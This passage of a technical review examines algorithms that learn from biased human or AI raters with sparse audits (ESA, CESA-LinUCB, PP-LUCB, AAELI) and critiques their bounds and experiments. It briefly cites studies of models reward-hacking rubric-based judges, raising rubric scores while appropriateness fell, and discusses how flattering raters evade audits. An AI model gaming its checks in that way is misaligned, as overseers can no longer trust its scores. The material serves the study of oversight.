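They also report that when every rater is biased, ESA detects this, drives all the weights to zero and falls back on a random policy, which they present as a safe failure. But the algorithm cannot drive all the weights to zero, because step 4 makes them add up to 1 after each audit. At least one of the ten raters therefore always has a weight of 0.1 or more. If all ten make equally large errors, their weights stay equal and ESA becomes the plain average, which follows the biased raters.

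If the raters' errors differ, ESA gradually shifts weight to the rater with the smallest errors. If nine raters miss by 1.0 on every audit and the tenth misses by 0.8, the tenth has 94% of the weight after 50 audits. The developer could not tell from the weights that this rater is also unreliable, because they reflect only how raters compare with one another.

One remedy is to add an imaginary rater who gives no scores and is assigned a fixed error, such as 0.3, on every audit. If all ten real raters have an error of 0.8 on each audit, the imaginary rater holds 94% of the weight after 20 audits, and the developer knows to stop training on the ratings. The fixed error would have to be high enough to allow for noise in the audits, because noise gives even an honest rater some error.

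In the noise test, ESA did steadily worse as the audits became less accurate, but its regret remained sublinear even at the highest noise level, 2.0. The calculation above suggests why. With that much noise and a bias of 1, about 40% of audits land closer to the biased score than to the honest one, but the margin of 0.2 still brings the biased share below 3% after about 50 of the roughly 500 audits in a 5,000-round run. This tolerance depends on the audit errors averaging out. If the audits favored flattering answers, more of them would strengthen trust in the wrong raters.

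The value of η mattered less. Learning was slower at 0.1 than at 0.5, and raising it to 2.0 brought little further benefit.

Ghasemi and Crowley also compared ESA with imitation, in which a learner copies behavior instead of maximizing a reward. They used a simplified version of generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains a learner until a second network cannot distinguish its behavior from the behavior it is copying. The imitator earned a true reward of about 0.94, against 2.13 for ESA. It was almost bound to do poorly because it was set up to copy the majority of the raters, who were biased. The result is therefore little evidence about how well imitation would work if the learner first used audits to choose whom to copy.

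### A comparison the experiments leave out

In all three experiments, ESA had information from audits that the mean, the median, Dawid-Skene and the imitator did not. The comparison shows that audits help, but not that judging raters is the best use for them. A natural baseline would have been a learner that ignores the raters and trains on the audits alone.

In the bandit, such a learner might have done very well. If audits return the exact true reward, the learner needs to audit each of the ten actions only once, which takes about 100 rounds, and can then choose the best action every time. Even with noise of 2.0, 500 audits divided equally among the ten actions would estimate each action's reward to within about 0.3.

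ESA's advantage should appear when there are far more actions than raters, because learning whom to trust does not get harder as the number of actions grows. With an error gap of 1 and η at 0.5, three audits are enough to overturn a majority of eight to two, and 14 are enough to overturn a majority of 999 to one. The honest raters' scores then cover every action. A learner that relied on audits alone would need at least one for each action, or some way to generalize from the actions it had checked. Language models can produce an enormous number of different answers, so this is the case that matters most for them, but the experiments with ten actions and a single hopping robot don't test it.

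### Audits that check only part of the objective

The case for ESA depends on the idea that simple checks can reveal who understands a complicated objective. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that an audit might check safety limits, physical constants or logical facts. But only one of their three experiments, the gridworld, clearly uses a check that covers less than the full objective, and the biased raters in that experiment were wrong about everything that mattered.

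Pass-or-fail checks raise another problem, because ESA compares the audit result with a rating on a continuous scale. Suppose 80% of audited answers pass (scored 1) and the rest fail (scored 0). An honest rater typically gives passing answers 0.7 and failing ones 0.2, for an average error of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28. A rater who gives every answer 1.0 is wrong only about the failures, for an average error of 0.20, so ESA will come to give this rater more weight than the honest one.

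This reversal happens whenever more than about 73% of the audited answers pass, so it becomes more likely as the learner improves. Squaring the errors helps, because it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. In the example, the honest rater's average squared error is 0.08 and the praiser's is 0.20. But if more than 91% of answers pass, the praiser again has the lower error. It would be safer to test whether a rater scores passing answers higher than failing ones, which a praiser never does.

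Research on rubrics, the lists of criteria that AI judges use to score answers, suggests how far written checks can diverge from the real objective. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models whose scores for covering the required content rose by 5 points in training, while their scores for appropriateness, which the training criteria did not include, fell by 28. The same judge scored both, so the difference came from what it checked. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

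Those models were trained directly on the checks, so exploiting gaps in them could raise their reward. An ESA learner never receives the audit result as a reward, so it can't game the checks in the same way. But raters whose errors fall outside the checks keep their influence, and the learner can exploit whatever they overrate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reached a related conclusion. Random errors mostly slow training down, while mistaken approvals that a model can learn to trigger may stop or ruin its progress, sometimes even when they are rare at first. The share of raters' errors that the audits catch is therefore a poor measure of safety.

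A study of human annotators offers some support for judging raters by a few checks. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested questions with known answers on 90 people comparing pairs of AI responses. Some of the questions looked like ordinary work, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got all the realistic questions right were more accurate on the rest of the work than those who missed at least one. The explicit instructions were less effective at separating careful annotators from careless ones.

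Liu and colleagues recommend that such questions have clear answers and resemble the ordinary work in format and content. The lava audit meets the first requirement but not the second, since it covers one kind of square and the harmful bias is about another. For their own questions, they picked the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. This method has a weakness too, because a reward model that has learned to favor agreement may be very confident about an agreeable wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the selection, and a developer worried about sycophancy should treat this step as essential.

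The study mainly concerns raters' effort. A check on almost any question is likely to reveal carelessness, but it may miss sycophancy, since a rater could pass every factual check and still reward flattering advice on personal matters.

A developer can test whether simple checks are good enough before relying on them. Experts would judge a random sample of the actions the learner takes, including some that no rule can check. The developer would then compare each rater's errors on this sample with their errors on the simple checks. If the raters who do badly on one also do badly on the other, the simple checks can do most of the auditing. If not, the audits need expert judgment, and its cost limits how many there can be.

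ESA assigns each rater a single trust weight, even when its audits accurately measure the full objective. If a rater's honesty depends on the subject, that weight mostly reflects the subject audited most often. Ghasemi and Crowley address this problem in their later paper.

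## Learning where each rater can be trusted

A single trust weight per rater fails when nobody in the pool is reliable on every subject. Suppose four raters give honest scores on arithmetic but reversed scores on politics, four others do the opposite, and two praise everything. If audits cover both subjects equally, ESA gives neither group of four a lasting advantage, so their scores cancel out on both subjects. A learner that kept a separate weight for each rater on each subject could get the right answers from the same ten raters.

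*Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) also notes that an overall score can make an expert in one field look unreliable. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Annotator Expertise in the Semi-Supervised Learning Scenario*, had already let each labeler's accuracy vary with the item, so that a labeler could do well on sharp images and badly on noisy ones. Both methods infer accuracy from the labels, without known answers, so they are vulnerable to a bias that most labelers share.

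Ghasemi and Crowley train a similar model on audits instead. Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, dates from March 2026, and they later revised its theory. CESA stands for Contextual Epistemic Source Alignment, and LinUCB is an older bandit algorithm that chooses the actions.

### How LinUCB chooses an action

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, a linear bandit algorithm developed to pick news stories for visitors to Yahoo's front page. LinUCB treats the chance of a click as a weighted sum of features of the visitor and the story. It estimates the weights for each story by ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the weights near zero until there is enough data to move them.

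Like UCB, LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus depends on the context:

score of an action = x · θ + α × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x contains the features, θ contains the estimated weights for that action, and α sets the size of the bonus. The matrix A records the contexts in which the learner has tried the action. It starts as the identity matrix, and each trial adds xxᵀ.

For example, let x be (1, 0) for an arithmetic question and (0, 1) for a political one. After 99 trials of an action on arithmetic and none on politics, its bonus is 0.1α for the next arithmetic question and α for the first political one. The learner can therefore have a precise estimate of an action's reward on one subject and still explore that action on another. The method got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored context, on more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo.

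LinUCB treats the reward it receives as the true reward. If most raters are honest about arithmetic but flatter users about politics, it will learn to give good answers about arithmetic and flattering ones about politics.

### What CESA-LinUCB adds

CESA-LinUCB gives each rater a trust model that estimates the probability that the rater is reliable in the current context. The model multiplies the features by that rater's weights, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Each round has five steps.

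1. Read the context and predict how far to trust each rater.
2. Choose the action with the highest LinUCB score.
3. Collect every rater's score for that action.
4. With a probability equal to the audit rate, check the action. The audit returns 1 if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. Label each rater reliable if their score is close to the result and unreliable if not, then move their trust model slightly toward the label.
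5. Whether or not there was an audit, update the regression for the chosen action. Count each rater's score in proportion to the trust predicted in step 1.

In the two-subject example, trust in a rater starts at 0.5 on both subjects, and the step size is 1. If the rater matches one arithmetic audit, trust rises to 0.62 on arithmetic and stays at 0.5 on politics. After ten matches on arithmetic and ten misses on politics, trust is 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.09 on politics. With more realistic features, an audit of one question also changes trust in the rater on similar questions, so the learner doesn't have to audit every kind of question separately.

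The trust model takes the question as input, but not the action. Ghasemi and Crowley define a rater as reliable in a context only if their bias is small for every possible action, but each audit tests only the action the learner chose.

Unlike ESA's weights, these trust scores need not add up to 1. If every rater has a low trust score on some subject, their ratings add little to the regression and the exploration bonus stays large. But these small contributions accumulate. Ten raters with a trust score of 0.01 each together contribute a tenth of a fully trusted rating per round. After 1,000 rounds they have contributed as much as 100 fully trusted ratings, and if the learner has no other information, its estimates will settle near the average of their biased ratings.

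Developers of AI judges have tried related designs. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for each judge, task and measure of quality to predict whether the judge's score will fall within a set distance of a human expert's. This is close to what CESA-LinUCB learns from audits, but the models are trained in advance on expert-scored examples. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates the reliability of AI judges, in one version separately for each aspect of quality. It uses no human labels, so it could rate judges as reliable because they share a bias.

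### Two ways to misjudge a rater

The learner can trust a biased rater or distrust an honest one, and a lemma in the paper shows that these mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose the true reward is 0.9 for action A and 0.2 for action B. Two honest raters each have a trust of 1, while eight biased raters score A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. If the learner gives each biased rater a trust of 0.3, the weighted rating is 0.52 for A and 0.58 for B. The learner will then choose B and lose 0.7 per round for as long as it keeps trusting the biased raters that much, because more ratings only make the wrong estimate more precise.

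If the learner instead ignores one of the two honest raters and all eight biased ones, the remaining ratings are noisier but still right on average. By the lemma, keeping a fraction ρ of the honest feedback multiplies the usual regret by 1/√ρ. Keeping a quarter of it therefore doubles the regret, which still grows more slowly than time.

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) proves that LinUCB and similar algorithms can fail when rewards are not exactly linear. Any algorithm with the best possible regret on exactly linear rewards must have regret proportional to time on some problem where rewards are not linear. Trusting a biased rater can create such a problem, since the rater's errors may not fit the linear model.

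The lemma considers the two mistakes separately, but they can do more harm together. In the example, a trust of 0.1 in each biased rater is safe while each honest rater has a trust of 1, because the honest raters' total is 2 and the biased raters' total is 0.8. If the trust in each honest rater falls to 0.3, their total is only 0.6, and B wins. A developer could guard against this by setting any trust score below 0.5 to zero. This would sometimes discard honest ratings, but that usually does less harm than counting biased ones.

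Old mistakes also stay in the regression unless, as with ESA, the developer stores the raw scores and refits after each audit.

### The regret bound

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that, with high probability, true regret over T rounds grows no faster than the following sum, leaving out constants and logarithms:

√(T × V / p) + d × √T + ε × T

The first term is the regret from learning whom to trust at an audit rate of p. V, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a boundary the trust model can draw between contexts where a rater is reliable and contexts where they are not. For a straight boundary, V is d + 1, where d is the number of features. The second term is the usual regret from learning the rewards with LinUCB. The third is the regret from small biases that go uncorrected, because a rater who is off by at most ε still counts as reliable.

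The first of the proof's three assumptions is that the trust model can represent each rater's true pattern of reliability. A straight boundary can separate arithmetic from politics, but it can't describe a rater who is honest about moderate politicians and biased about those at both extremes. The features must also reveal when the bias occurs. For example, a rater who agrees with users is biased when the user is wrong, but the question may not show whether the user is wrong.

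Second, in every context an audit must label each rater correctly more than half the time, by some fixed margin. Third, any bias that the learner wrongly trusts must affect its estimates. This assumption supports the lemma's claim that misplaced trust does lasting harm, but an upper bound on regret shouldn't need it, since bias that doesn't affect the estimates adds no regret.

With 5,000 rounds, 20 features and an audit rate of 5%, the first term is about 1,449 and the second about 1,414, for a total of roughly 2,860 before constants and logarithms. A learner that always picked a worthless action over a perfect one would lose 5,000, and a baseline that clearly failed in the paper's experiment lost a little over 1,900. The bound is therefore almost uninformative at this horizon. The sum of the two terms averages less than 0.1 per round only after about 164,000 rounds.

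The omitted logarithms matter too. For an algorithm similar to LinUCB, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) gives a bound whose main term is d × √T × log T. At 5,000 rounds, that term alone is about 12,000, more than twice the largest possible loss.

The third term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret is sublinear only if trusted raters have no bias. With ε at 0.05, the term adds 250 over 5,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million. It may also be too small by a factor of √d. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) gives d√T + ε√d × T as the best achievable rate in several settings when rewards deviate from a linear model by up to ε. With 20 features, the extra √d would raise the 250 to about 1,100.

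An earlier version of the paper gave the regret from learning trust as √(T × V), which omitted the audit rate. Under that formula, regret would be the same with one audit in a million rounds as with one in every round. The revision corrected this but made a stronger claim about the new term.

### Is the dependence on audits optimal?

Ghasemi and Crowley say that the factor 1/√p in their bound matches the need for audits that their impossibility theorem establishes. The theorem shows that a learner may need some audits, but not that the loss must grow like √(T/p).

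Suppose the learner must find out whether A or B is better in some disputed contexts, the gap between them is 0.7, and an audit always reports correctly whether the chosen action is the best one. The first audit in those contexts then shows which action is better. At a 5% audit rate, it comes after about 20 disputed rounds, during which a learner that picks A or B with equal probability loses about 7 in total. This loss doesn't depend on how many rounds follow.

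Noise in the audits alone doesn't make regret grow over time. If the chance of a favorable result differs between the two worlds by only the reward gap Δ, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² audits to tell them apart. That takes 1/(pΔ²) disputed rounds and adds about 1/(pΔ) in regret, which is 29 for a gap of 0.7, ignoring constant factors.

The rate √(T/p) appears when audits are noisy and the gap also shrinks as the horizon grows. With a gap of about 1/√(pT), the learner remains unsure until the end and loses about that much per round, or about √(T/p) in total. At 5,000 rounds and a 5% audit rate, the gap would be 0.063 and the loss about 316. This worst case is legitimate, but the theorem doesn't establish it because it keeps the gap fixed. The proof also defines the audit as reporting exactly whether the action is optimal, then counts the information as if the audit were noisy.

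A different kind of audit can do better even in the worst case. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, a check names the best action before the learner acts, instead of judging an action already taken. If the learner gets feedback only in the k audited rounds out of T, and k is large enough, its regret is on the order of T²/k². At a fixed audit rate p, this is 1/p², or 400 at 5%, and it doesn't increase with the number of rounds. Ordinary checks at the same rate would give about 1,400 on the same scale after 100,000 rounds. However, naming the best action usually takes more work than judging one.

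The paper's second assumption, that audit labels are more likely right than wrong by a fixed margin in every context, also points to a faster rate. It makes learning a rater's reliability a fairly easy classification problem. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, showed that the error of the best-fitting classifier then shrinks roughly like V/n after n labels, rather than √(V/n), with an extra logarithmic factor when the boundaries are linear.

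For 20 features and labels that are right 75% of the time, the slower rate gives an excess error of about 4.6% after 10,000 audits and 0.46% after a million. The faster rate gives about 2.4% and 0.04%, again ignoring constants. So the printed bound can be improved under its own assumptions when the margin stays fixed. But neither rate applies directly to CESA-LinUCB, because both rates are for a classifier fitted to all the audits at once, and CESA-LinUCB takes a single small step after each audit.

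### The hostile-majority experiment

Ghasemi and Crowley tested the algorithm in a simulation with 20 features, five actions and the ten raters described earlier: two honest raters, five praisers and three "contextual liars", who invert the reward in half of the possible contexts.

CESA-LinUCB's true regret leveled off near 100. Ordinary LinUCB, trained on the average rating, kept losing reward, and a version trained on the median rating did much worse, with regret above 1,900. With the same trust models, replacing LinUCB with Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing random samples from its current probability distribution over expected rewards, gave a regret of about 750.

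The table shows what the mean and median of the ten scores would be without noise, assuming that the three liars have the same dishonest half and invert a reward by subtracting it from 1.

| True reward of an action | Mean or median where the liars are honest | Mean where they lie | Median where they lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
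| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Where the liars lie, the mean ranks the actions in exactly the wrong order, because three inverted scores outweigh two honest ones.

The median also fails. The five praisers' scores of 1.0 make up the upper half, so the median is the midpoint between 1.0 and the highest score from anyone else. That score comes from an honest rater when the action is good and from a liar when it is bad. A worthless action gets a median of 1.0 because all three liars also give it 1.0, so it ranks above an action worth 0.9.

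Ghasemi and Crowley attribute the median's poor result to the praisers and liars, who together control it. That explains why the median fails, but not why it does worse than the mean, which prefers the worst action every time in the liars' half. Something else in the simulation probably matters, such as the noise or the way a straight-line regression handles scores that rise at both ends. The result is a good reason not to rely on medians here, but it doesn't show that the mean is better in general.

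Varying the audit rate produced what the paper calls a "phase transition". Below 1% the learner did badly, at 5% it did well, and auditing every round helped hardly any more. Over 5,000 rounds, a 1% rate gives about 50 audits and a 5% rate about 250. Each trust model has about 20 weights to learn, so there are only two or three audits per weight at 1% and about twelve at 5%. The number of audits relative to the size of the trust model probably matters more than the rate, and a model with thousands of features could need far more than 250.

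#### What the simulation leaves untested

The experiment doesn't require contextual trust. Since two raters are honest in every context, a method with one weight per rater, such as ESA, could learn to follow those two and ignore the other eight. The plotted trust weights suggest that CESA-LinUCB did much the same. The honest raters held most of the weight, between 0.6 and 0.8, while the liars' and praisers' weights overlapped at around 0.15.

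Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that the liars were often in their dishonest half. But a trust model that had learned the boundary between the two halves should assign the liars high trust in their honest half, and the plot doesn't clearly show this. A much better test would use a pool where nobody is honest everywhere, like the one with four arithmetic experts and four political experts.

The simulated lies may also be detectable without audits. If true rewards are linear in the features, as the method assumes, an honest rater's scores follow one straight line across all contexts. A contextual liar's scores bend at the boundary, and a praiser's are flat, so fitting a separate regression to each rater would identify the honest pair. Real sycophantic raters may not show such patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm performs when only audits can reveal who is honest.

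This time Ghasemi and Crowley describe a baseline that trains on audits alone, but they give no result for it in the text. With 250 audits spread over five actions, it would have about 50 per action to estimate 20 weights from, so it might well do poorly. CESA-LinUCB gets more out of each audit, because a single audit labels all ten raters.

The theoretical bounds don't establish whether using raters is better than learning from audits alone. Li and colleagues state that a regret bound of order √(K × d × T) can be proved for K fixed actions. A learner that relied only on audits, and so saw a reward in a fraction p = 5% of rounds, would have a bound of about √(K × d × T / p). With the experiment's settings, that is 3,160, about 10% more than CESA-LinUCB's 2,860. As with ESA, the advantage of using raters should grow with the number of actions. With 500 actions, the audit-only bound would be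 ten times as high.

### When good choices make praise look reliable

CESA-LinUCB's pass-or-fail audits increasingly favor praisers as the learner improves, as they can under ESA.

Suppose the true reward is 0.9 for good actions and 0.2 for bad ones. The honest raters' noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a score counts as a match if it is within 0.3 of the audit result. The table shows how often each kind of rater's scores would match.

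| Share of audited actions that are good | Honest rater | Praiser | Contextual liar, where lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | 20% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 77% | 50% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 83% | 95% | Under 1% |

Once more than about 81% of audits show a good action, praisers look more reliable than honest raters. Liars remain easy to catch because they give low scores to the good actions the learner is choosing.

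This also undermines the regret bound. Praisers overrate bad actions by 0.8, so their correct label is "unreliable", but they get that label only when the audited action is bad. Once the learner chooses good actions more than half the time in some context, most audits there mislabel the praisers, so the second assumption fails and the bound no longer covers a pool that includes them.

The damage is limited because constant praise still can't put B ahead of A. If trust settled at the match rates in the last row and the liars had no trust, A's lead in the weighted rating would be 0.18 instead of 0.70. Constant praise would, however, slow the learner down on new kinds of questions and new actions. The learner's mistakes there would produce some bad audits, which would lower trust in the praisers again, at least for similar questions.

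In the published experiment the praisers' weight stayed low, which seems to contradict this prediction. The best of the five actions may often have had a true reward well below 1, so the simulated audits showed that a score of 1.0 was clearly too high. Or the learner may still have taken enough bad actions during those 5,000 rounds to keep the praisers' weight low. A longer run that reports the share of good audits alongside each rater's trust would distinguish between these explanations.

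Auditing other actions would help. If one of the five actions is good and the learner audits one at random, only 20% of the results are good, as in the table's first row. Praisers then match 20% of audits and honest raters match 72%. The labels for praisers are right 80% of the time no matter how well the learner performs, so the second assumption holds for them again. A's lead recovers to about 0.41.

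The raters would have to score the extra action as well, since CESA-LinUCB normally collects ratings only for the action the learner took. A language model can easily write an alternative answer that the raters and the auditor judge but no user sees. But the value of a medical treatment may become clear only when someone receives it. In the example, carrying out 250 random actions for audits would lose about 140 in true reward, more than the algorithm's entire regret in the experiment.

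Random audits also make it harder to catch a rater who is biased only against the best action, because only one audit in five tests that action. If the rater were honest about everything else, they would match about 55% of random audits but almost none of the audits of the best action. A developer who expects both kinds of bias should split the audits between the actions the learner chooses and those it doesn't.

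## Choosing what to verify and how much

CESA-LinUCB did well in simulation with 5% of rounds audited, but no single percentage suits every task. The number of audits a developer needs depends on what the audits have to determine, and it can be small when the ratings have already narrowed the truth down to a few possibilities.

### Checking blocs instead of raters

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a manager who wants to find the best items in a large pool. A share α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. Reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form a bloc containing at least α of the crowd. The crowd can contain at most 1/α separate blocs of that size. If 20% of raters are reliable, for example, there are at most five such blocs, regardless of the crowd's size. The manager only has to find out which bloc matches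 their own judgment.

Finding the blocs is the harder part. Each rater sees so few items that two raters rarely rate the same one, so the algorithm has to use the pattern of ratings across all raters.

1. Give each rater a random set of items. Put the scores in a table with one row per rater and one column per item, leaving most cells empty.
2. Estimate which items each rater would place in the top group, say the top tenth. The estimates should fit the observed scores, but a limit on the table's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) forces the rows to share a few common patterns.
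3. Have the manager rate a random sample of items after the raters have finished.
4. Score each row by how highly the manager rated the items in its top group. Keep the best rows, as many as there are reliable raters.
5. Average these rows and convert the averages into a final list by a randomized rounding step.

No row may have more than a tenth of the items in its top group. Without this rule, a rater could gain influence by giving half the items the highest score and the rest the lowest.

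Let β be the share of items the manager wants to find, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality. With as many items as raters, the theorem guarantees success with 99% probability if each rater supplies on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings and the manager supplies on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²), neither of which grows with the number of raters.

If 10% of the items are good, the tolerance is 0.1 and 20% of the raters are reliable, the manager's term is 1,000 ratings before constants and logarithms. This is roughly because measuring the quality of a list to within 0.1 takes about 100 ratings, and only one random item in ten is on any given list. Including the logarithm raises the figure to about 6,200.

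The per-rater term is 12.5 million. Nobody can rate more items than the pool contains, so, ignoring constants, the guarantee applies only to pools of at least 12.5 million items. Steinhardt and colleagues think this requirement is probably higher than necessary. It is also very sensitive to the inputs: either doubling the tolerance to 0.2 or raising the reliable share to 50% cuts it to roughly 800,000. For a pool of 5,000 items, a manager who can make 6,200 ratings could rate every item. The theorem is best read as showing that a manager's own work need not grow with the number of raters.

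The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, and that the manager's ratings are right on average even if they are noisy. It also requires each reliable rater to see, on average, any clear difference the manager sees between two items. Weak raters can meet this requirement, but the guarantee is then weaker. If reliable raters judge good and bad items correctly only 60% of the time, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to six times the tolerance, or 0.6 in the example. Raters who are accurate on facts but flattering on personal matters do not meet this requirement, so a developer would have to treat the two subjects as separate pools and check both.

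### Why auditing doubtful cases misleads

The manager in this method rates randomly chosen items. A developer may instead want to audit the answers on which an AI judge's confidence seems low, since those seem most likely to be mistakes.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers. It gives 0.9 to half of them, of which 60% are good, and 0.5 to the other half, of which 50% are good. The judge's mean score is therefore 0.70, and the true mean is 0.55. The developer can run 250 audits, each of which shows whether an answer is good (1) or bad (0). Scores of 0.5 look doubtful, so the developer audits 225 answers from that half and only 25 from the half with scores of 0.9.

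| Estimate of the true mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores alone | (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.70 |
| Average of the audited answers | (25 × 0.6 + 225 × 0.5) / 250 | 0.51 |
| Judge's mean minus its average error in the audits | 0.70 − (25 × 0.3 + 225 × 0) / 250 | 0.67 |
| Judge's mean minus its reweighted error | 0.70 − (25 × 20 × 0.3) / 1,000 | 0.55 |

The audits miss most of the judge's error because they concentrate on the half where its average error is zero. More audits in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If a rival action were truly worth 0.60, the developer would reject it because of the 0.67 estimate.

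The last row uses inverse-probability weighting, which divides each audited error by the chance that the answer had of being audited:

estimate = average judge score + (1/n) × sum over audits of (audit result − judge score) / audit probability

An answer with a score of 0.9 had a 1 in 20 chance of being audited, so each audited answer represents 20. Answers with a score of 0.5 had a 45% chance, so each audited one represents about 2.2, but their errors cancel. The weighting works because an answer that is less likely to be audited counts for proportionately more when it is.

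The developer has to select answers to audit at random, record each answer's probability of being selected, and keep that probability above zero. If the developer had audited no answers with scores of 0.9, no weighting could have revealed the problem.

Weighting removes the bias from targeted audits, but the estimate is still less precise than one from evenly spread audits. When 25 of the 250 targeted audits carry most of the weight, the standard error is about 0.060, compared with 0.033 for 250 audits spread evenly. About 80 evenly spread audits would have given the same standard error as the 250 targeted ones.

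*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen et al., 2026) shows that unweighted audits can reverse a ranking. In its example, the worse option has a true mean of 0.500 and the better one 0.625. If the developer audits every case with a judge score above 0.5 and, say, a tenth of the rest, the average audit result approaches 0.70 for the worse option and 0.32 for the better one.

Targeted audits can still save money if the developer audits each answer with a probability proportional to the typical size of the judge's error (the root mean square). This is about 0.57 for the answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.50 for the others, so the best audit rates are 27% and 23%, which are close to an even spread and far from 5% and 45%.

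### Finding the best option with a biased judge

Ao and colleagues built this correction into PP-LUCB, an algorithm for choosing among a few options, such as rival customer-service chatbots. An AI judge scores every case, and a human audit costs 20 times as much as one of those scores. They also prove that no procedure using the judge's scores alone can guarantee an error rate below 50%, much as the impossibility theorem for raters would suggest.

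1. For each option, compute the corrected average and a confidence interval.
2. Try the current leader and its strongest challenger, the rival with the highest upper limit, on new cases.
3. Audit each case with a probability that increases with the judge's typical error on similar cases, but never falls below a fixed minimum.
4. Stop when the leader's lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

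The intervals are "anytime-valid", meaning that with 95% probability they contain the true values at every moment of the run. With ordinary intervals, a developer who tests at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm.

In the March 2026 version, Ao and colleagues simulated four options with success rates of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%. The average total cost was 809 with targeted auditing and 1,552 with auditing at a constant rate. On real customer-support tickets, the algorithm found the best model in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by about 90%.

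The simulated saving is little evidence of protection from bias, because the same rule distorted the scores of all four options and the judge alone would have ranked them correctly. In a separate test, the bias differed between options, and the judge alone never found the best one.

The simulated runs also ended too early for the intervals in the proof. If the two best options had shared all 809 judge calls, the margin of error for each option's judge scores would have been about 0.11, even before adding the larger margin for the audit correction, and the options differ by only 0.10. The reported cost therefore does not seem to come from the stopping rule that the proof covers. In their November 2026 revision, Ao and colleagues report another four-option test in which all 1,000 runs kept valid intervals but none had stopped after 2,000 rounds.

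The revision adds a more practical way to reduce costs, since one audit can sometimes check several options at once, just as one audit in CESA-LinUCB labels all ten raters. For example, an expert's label of what a customer wanted shows which of the competing systems understood the request. In a simple two-option case with the same costs of 1 and 20, sharing labels lowers the cost of a reliable choice by 48%.

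Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 banking queries that four systems (two models, each with two prompts) had classified. They aimed to pick a system within one percentage point of the best. The systems gave different answers on only 47 queries.

| How the developer chose queries to label | Average labels | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| At random from the 47 with different answers | 28 | 43 |
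| Adaptively within those 47 | 24 | 39 |

Auditing disagreements works here because the developer only wants to rank the systems. When all four give the same answer, the label can't change the ranking. But it could show that all four are wrong, so a developer who skips these queries learns nothing about errors they all share.

### Targeting labels that are hard to predict

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler problem, estimating the average of the labels that humans would give. A developer could use its method, AAELI, to measure how often an AI judge agrees with people. Several inexpensive AI judges score each item. A statistical model learns from earlier human audits how well those scores predict the human label, and AAELI most often audits items whose labels are hard to predict.

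The method then tests each possible value of the average by simulating a gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. The method rejects the value once the gambler has turned 1 dollar into 20. A correct value has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected, so the developer can look at the results after each audit and stop at any time.

The table shows how many human labels AAELI needed on three datasets to produce an interval 0.10 wide.

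| Quantity estimated | AAELI | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and people in Chatbot Arena | About 870 | About 1,100 |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 |
| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 |

In simulations, Gao and colleagues varied only the rule for choosing audits. Their own rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than auditing at random. Auditing where the judges were uncertain did about as well as random auditing, and auditing where they disagreed did markedly worse.

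That last result matters for sycophancy because judges that are all biased toward flattery will agree about a flattering answer, so a developer who audits disagreements will tend to skip it.

Variation in difficulty limits how much a developer can gain by choosing audits well. If half of the human labels are as unpredictable as a coin toss and the judges can predict the other half with 95% accuracy, the ideal rule reduces the variance due to auditing by only 13% compared with random selection. A developer who has no good model of the judges' errors loses little by auditing at random.

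Gao and colleagues also made the simulated judges worse by inflating every judge's scores, raising the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and making all the judges misread about 8% of the items in the same way. The intervals remained valid each time because their validity depends on the random selection of audits, not on the quality of the judges, so poor judges only increase the number of audits needed.

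### Judges that improve with use

PP-LUCB gets a judge score for every case and then decides whether to add an audit. In a multi-fidelity bandit, the learner instead chooses each round between inexpensive, less accurate feedback and an expensive check. Earlier methods assumed the inexpensive source has a fixed error. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) model an error that shrinks as the learner uses the source, which might happen if the developer keeps calibrating an AI judge.

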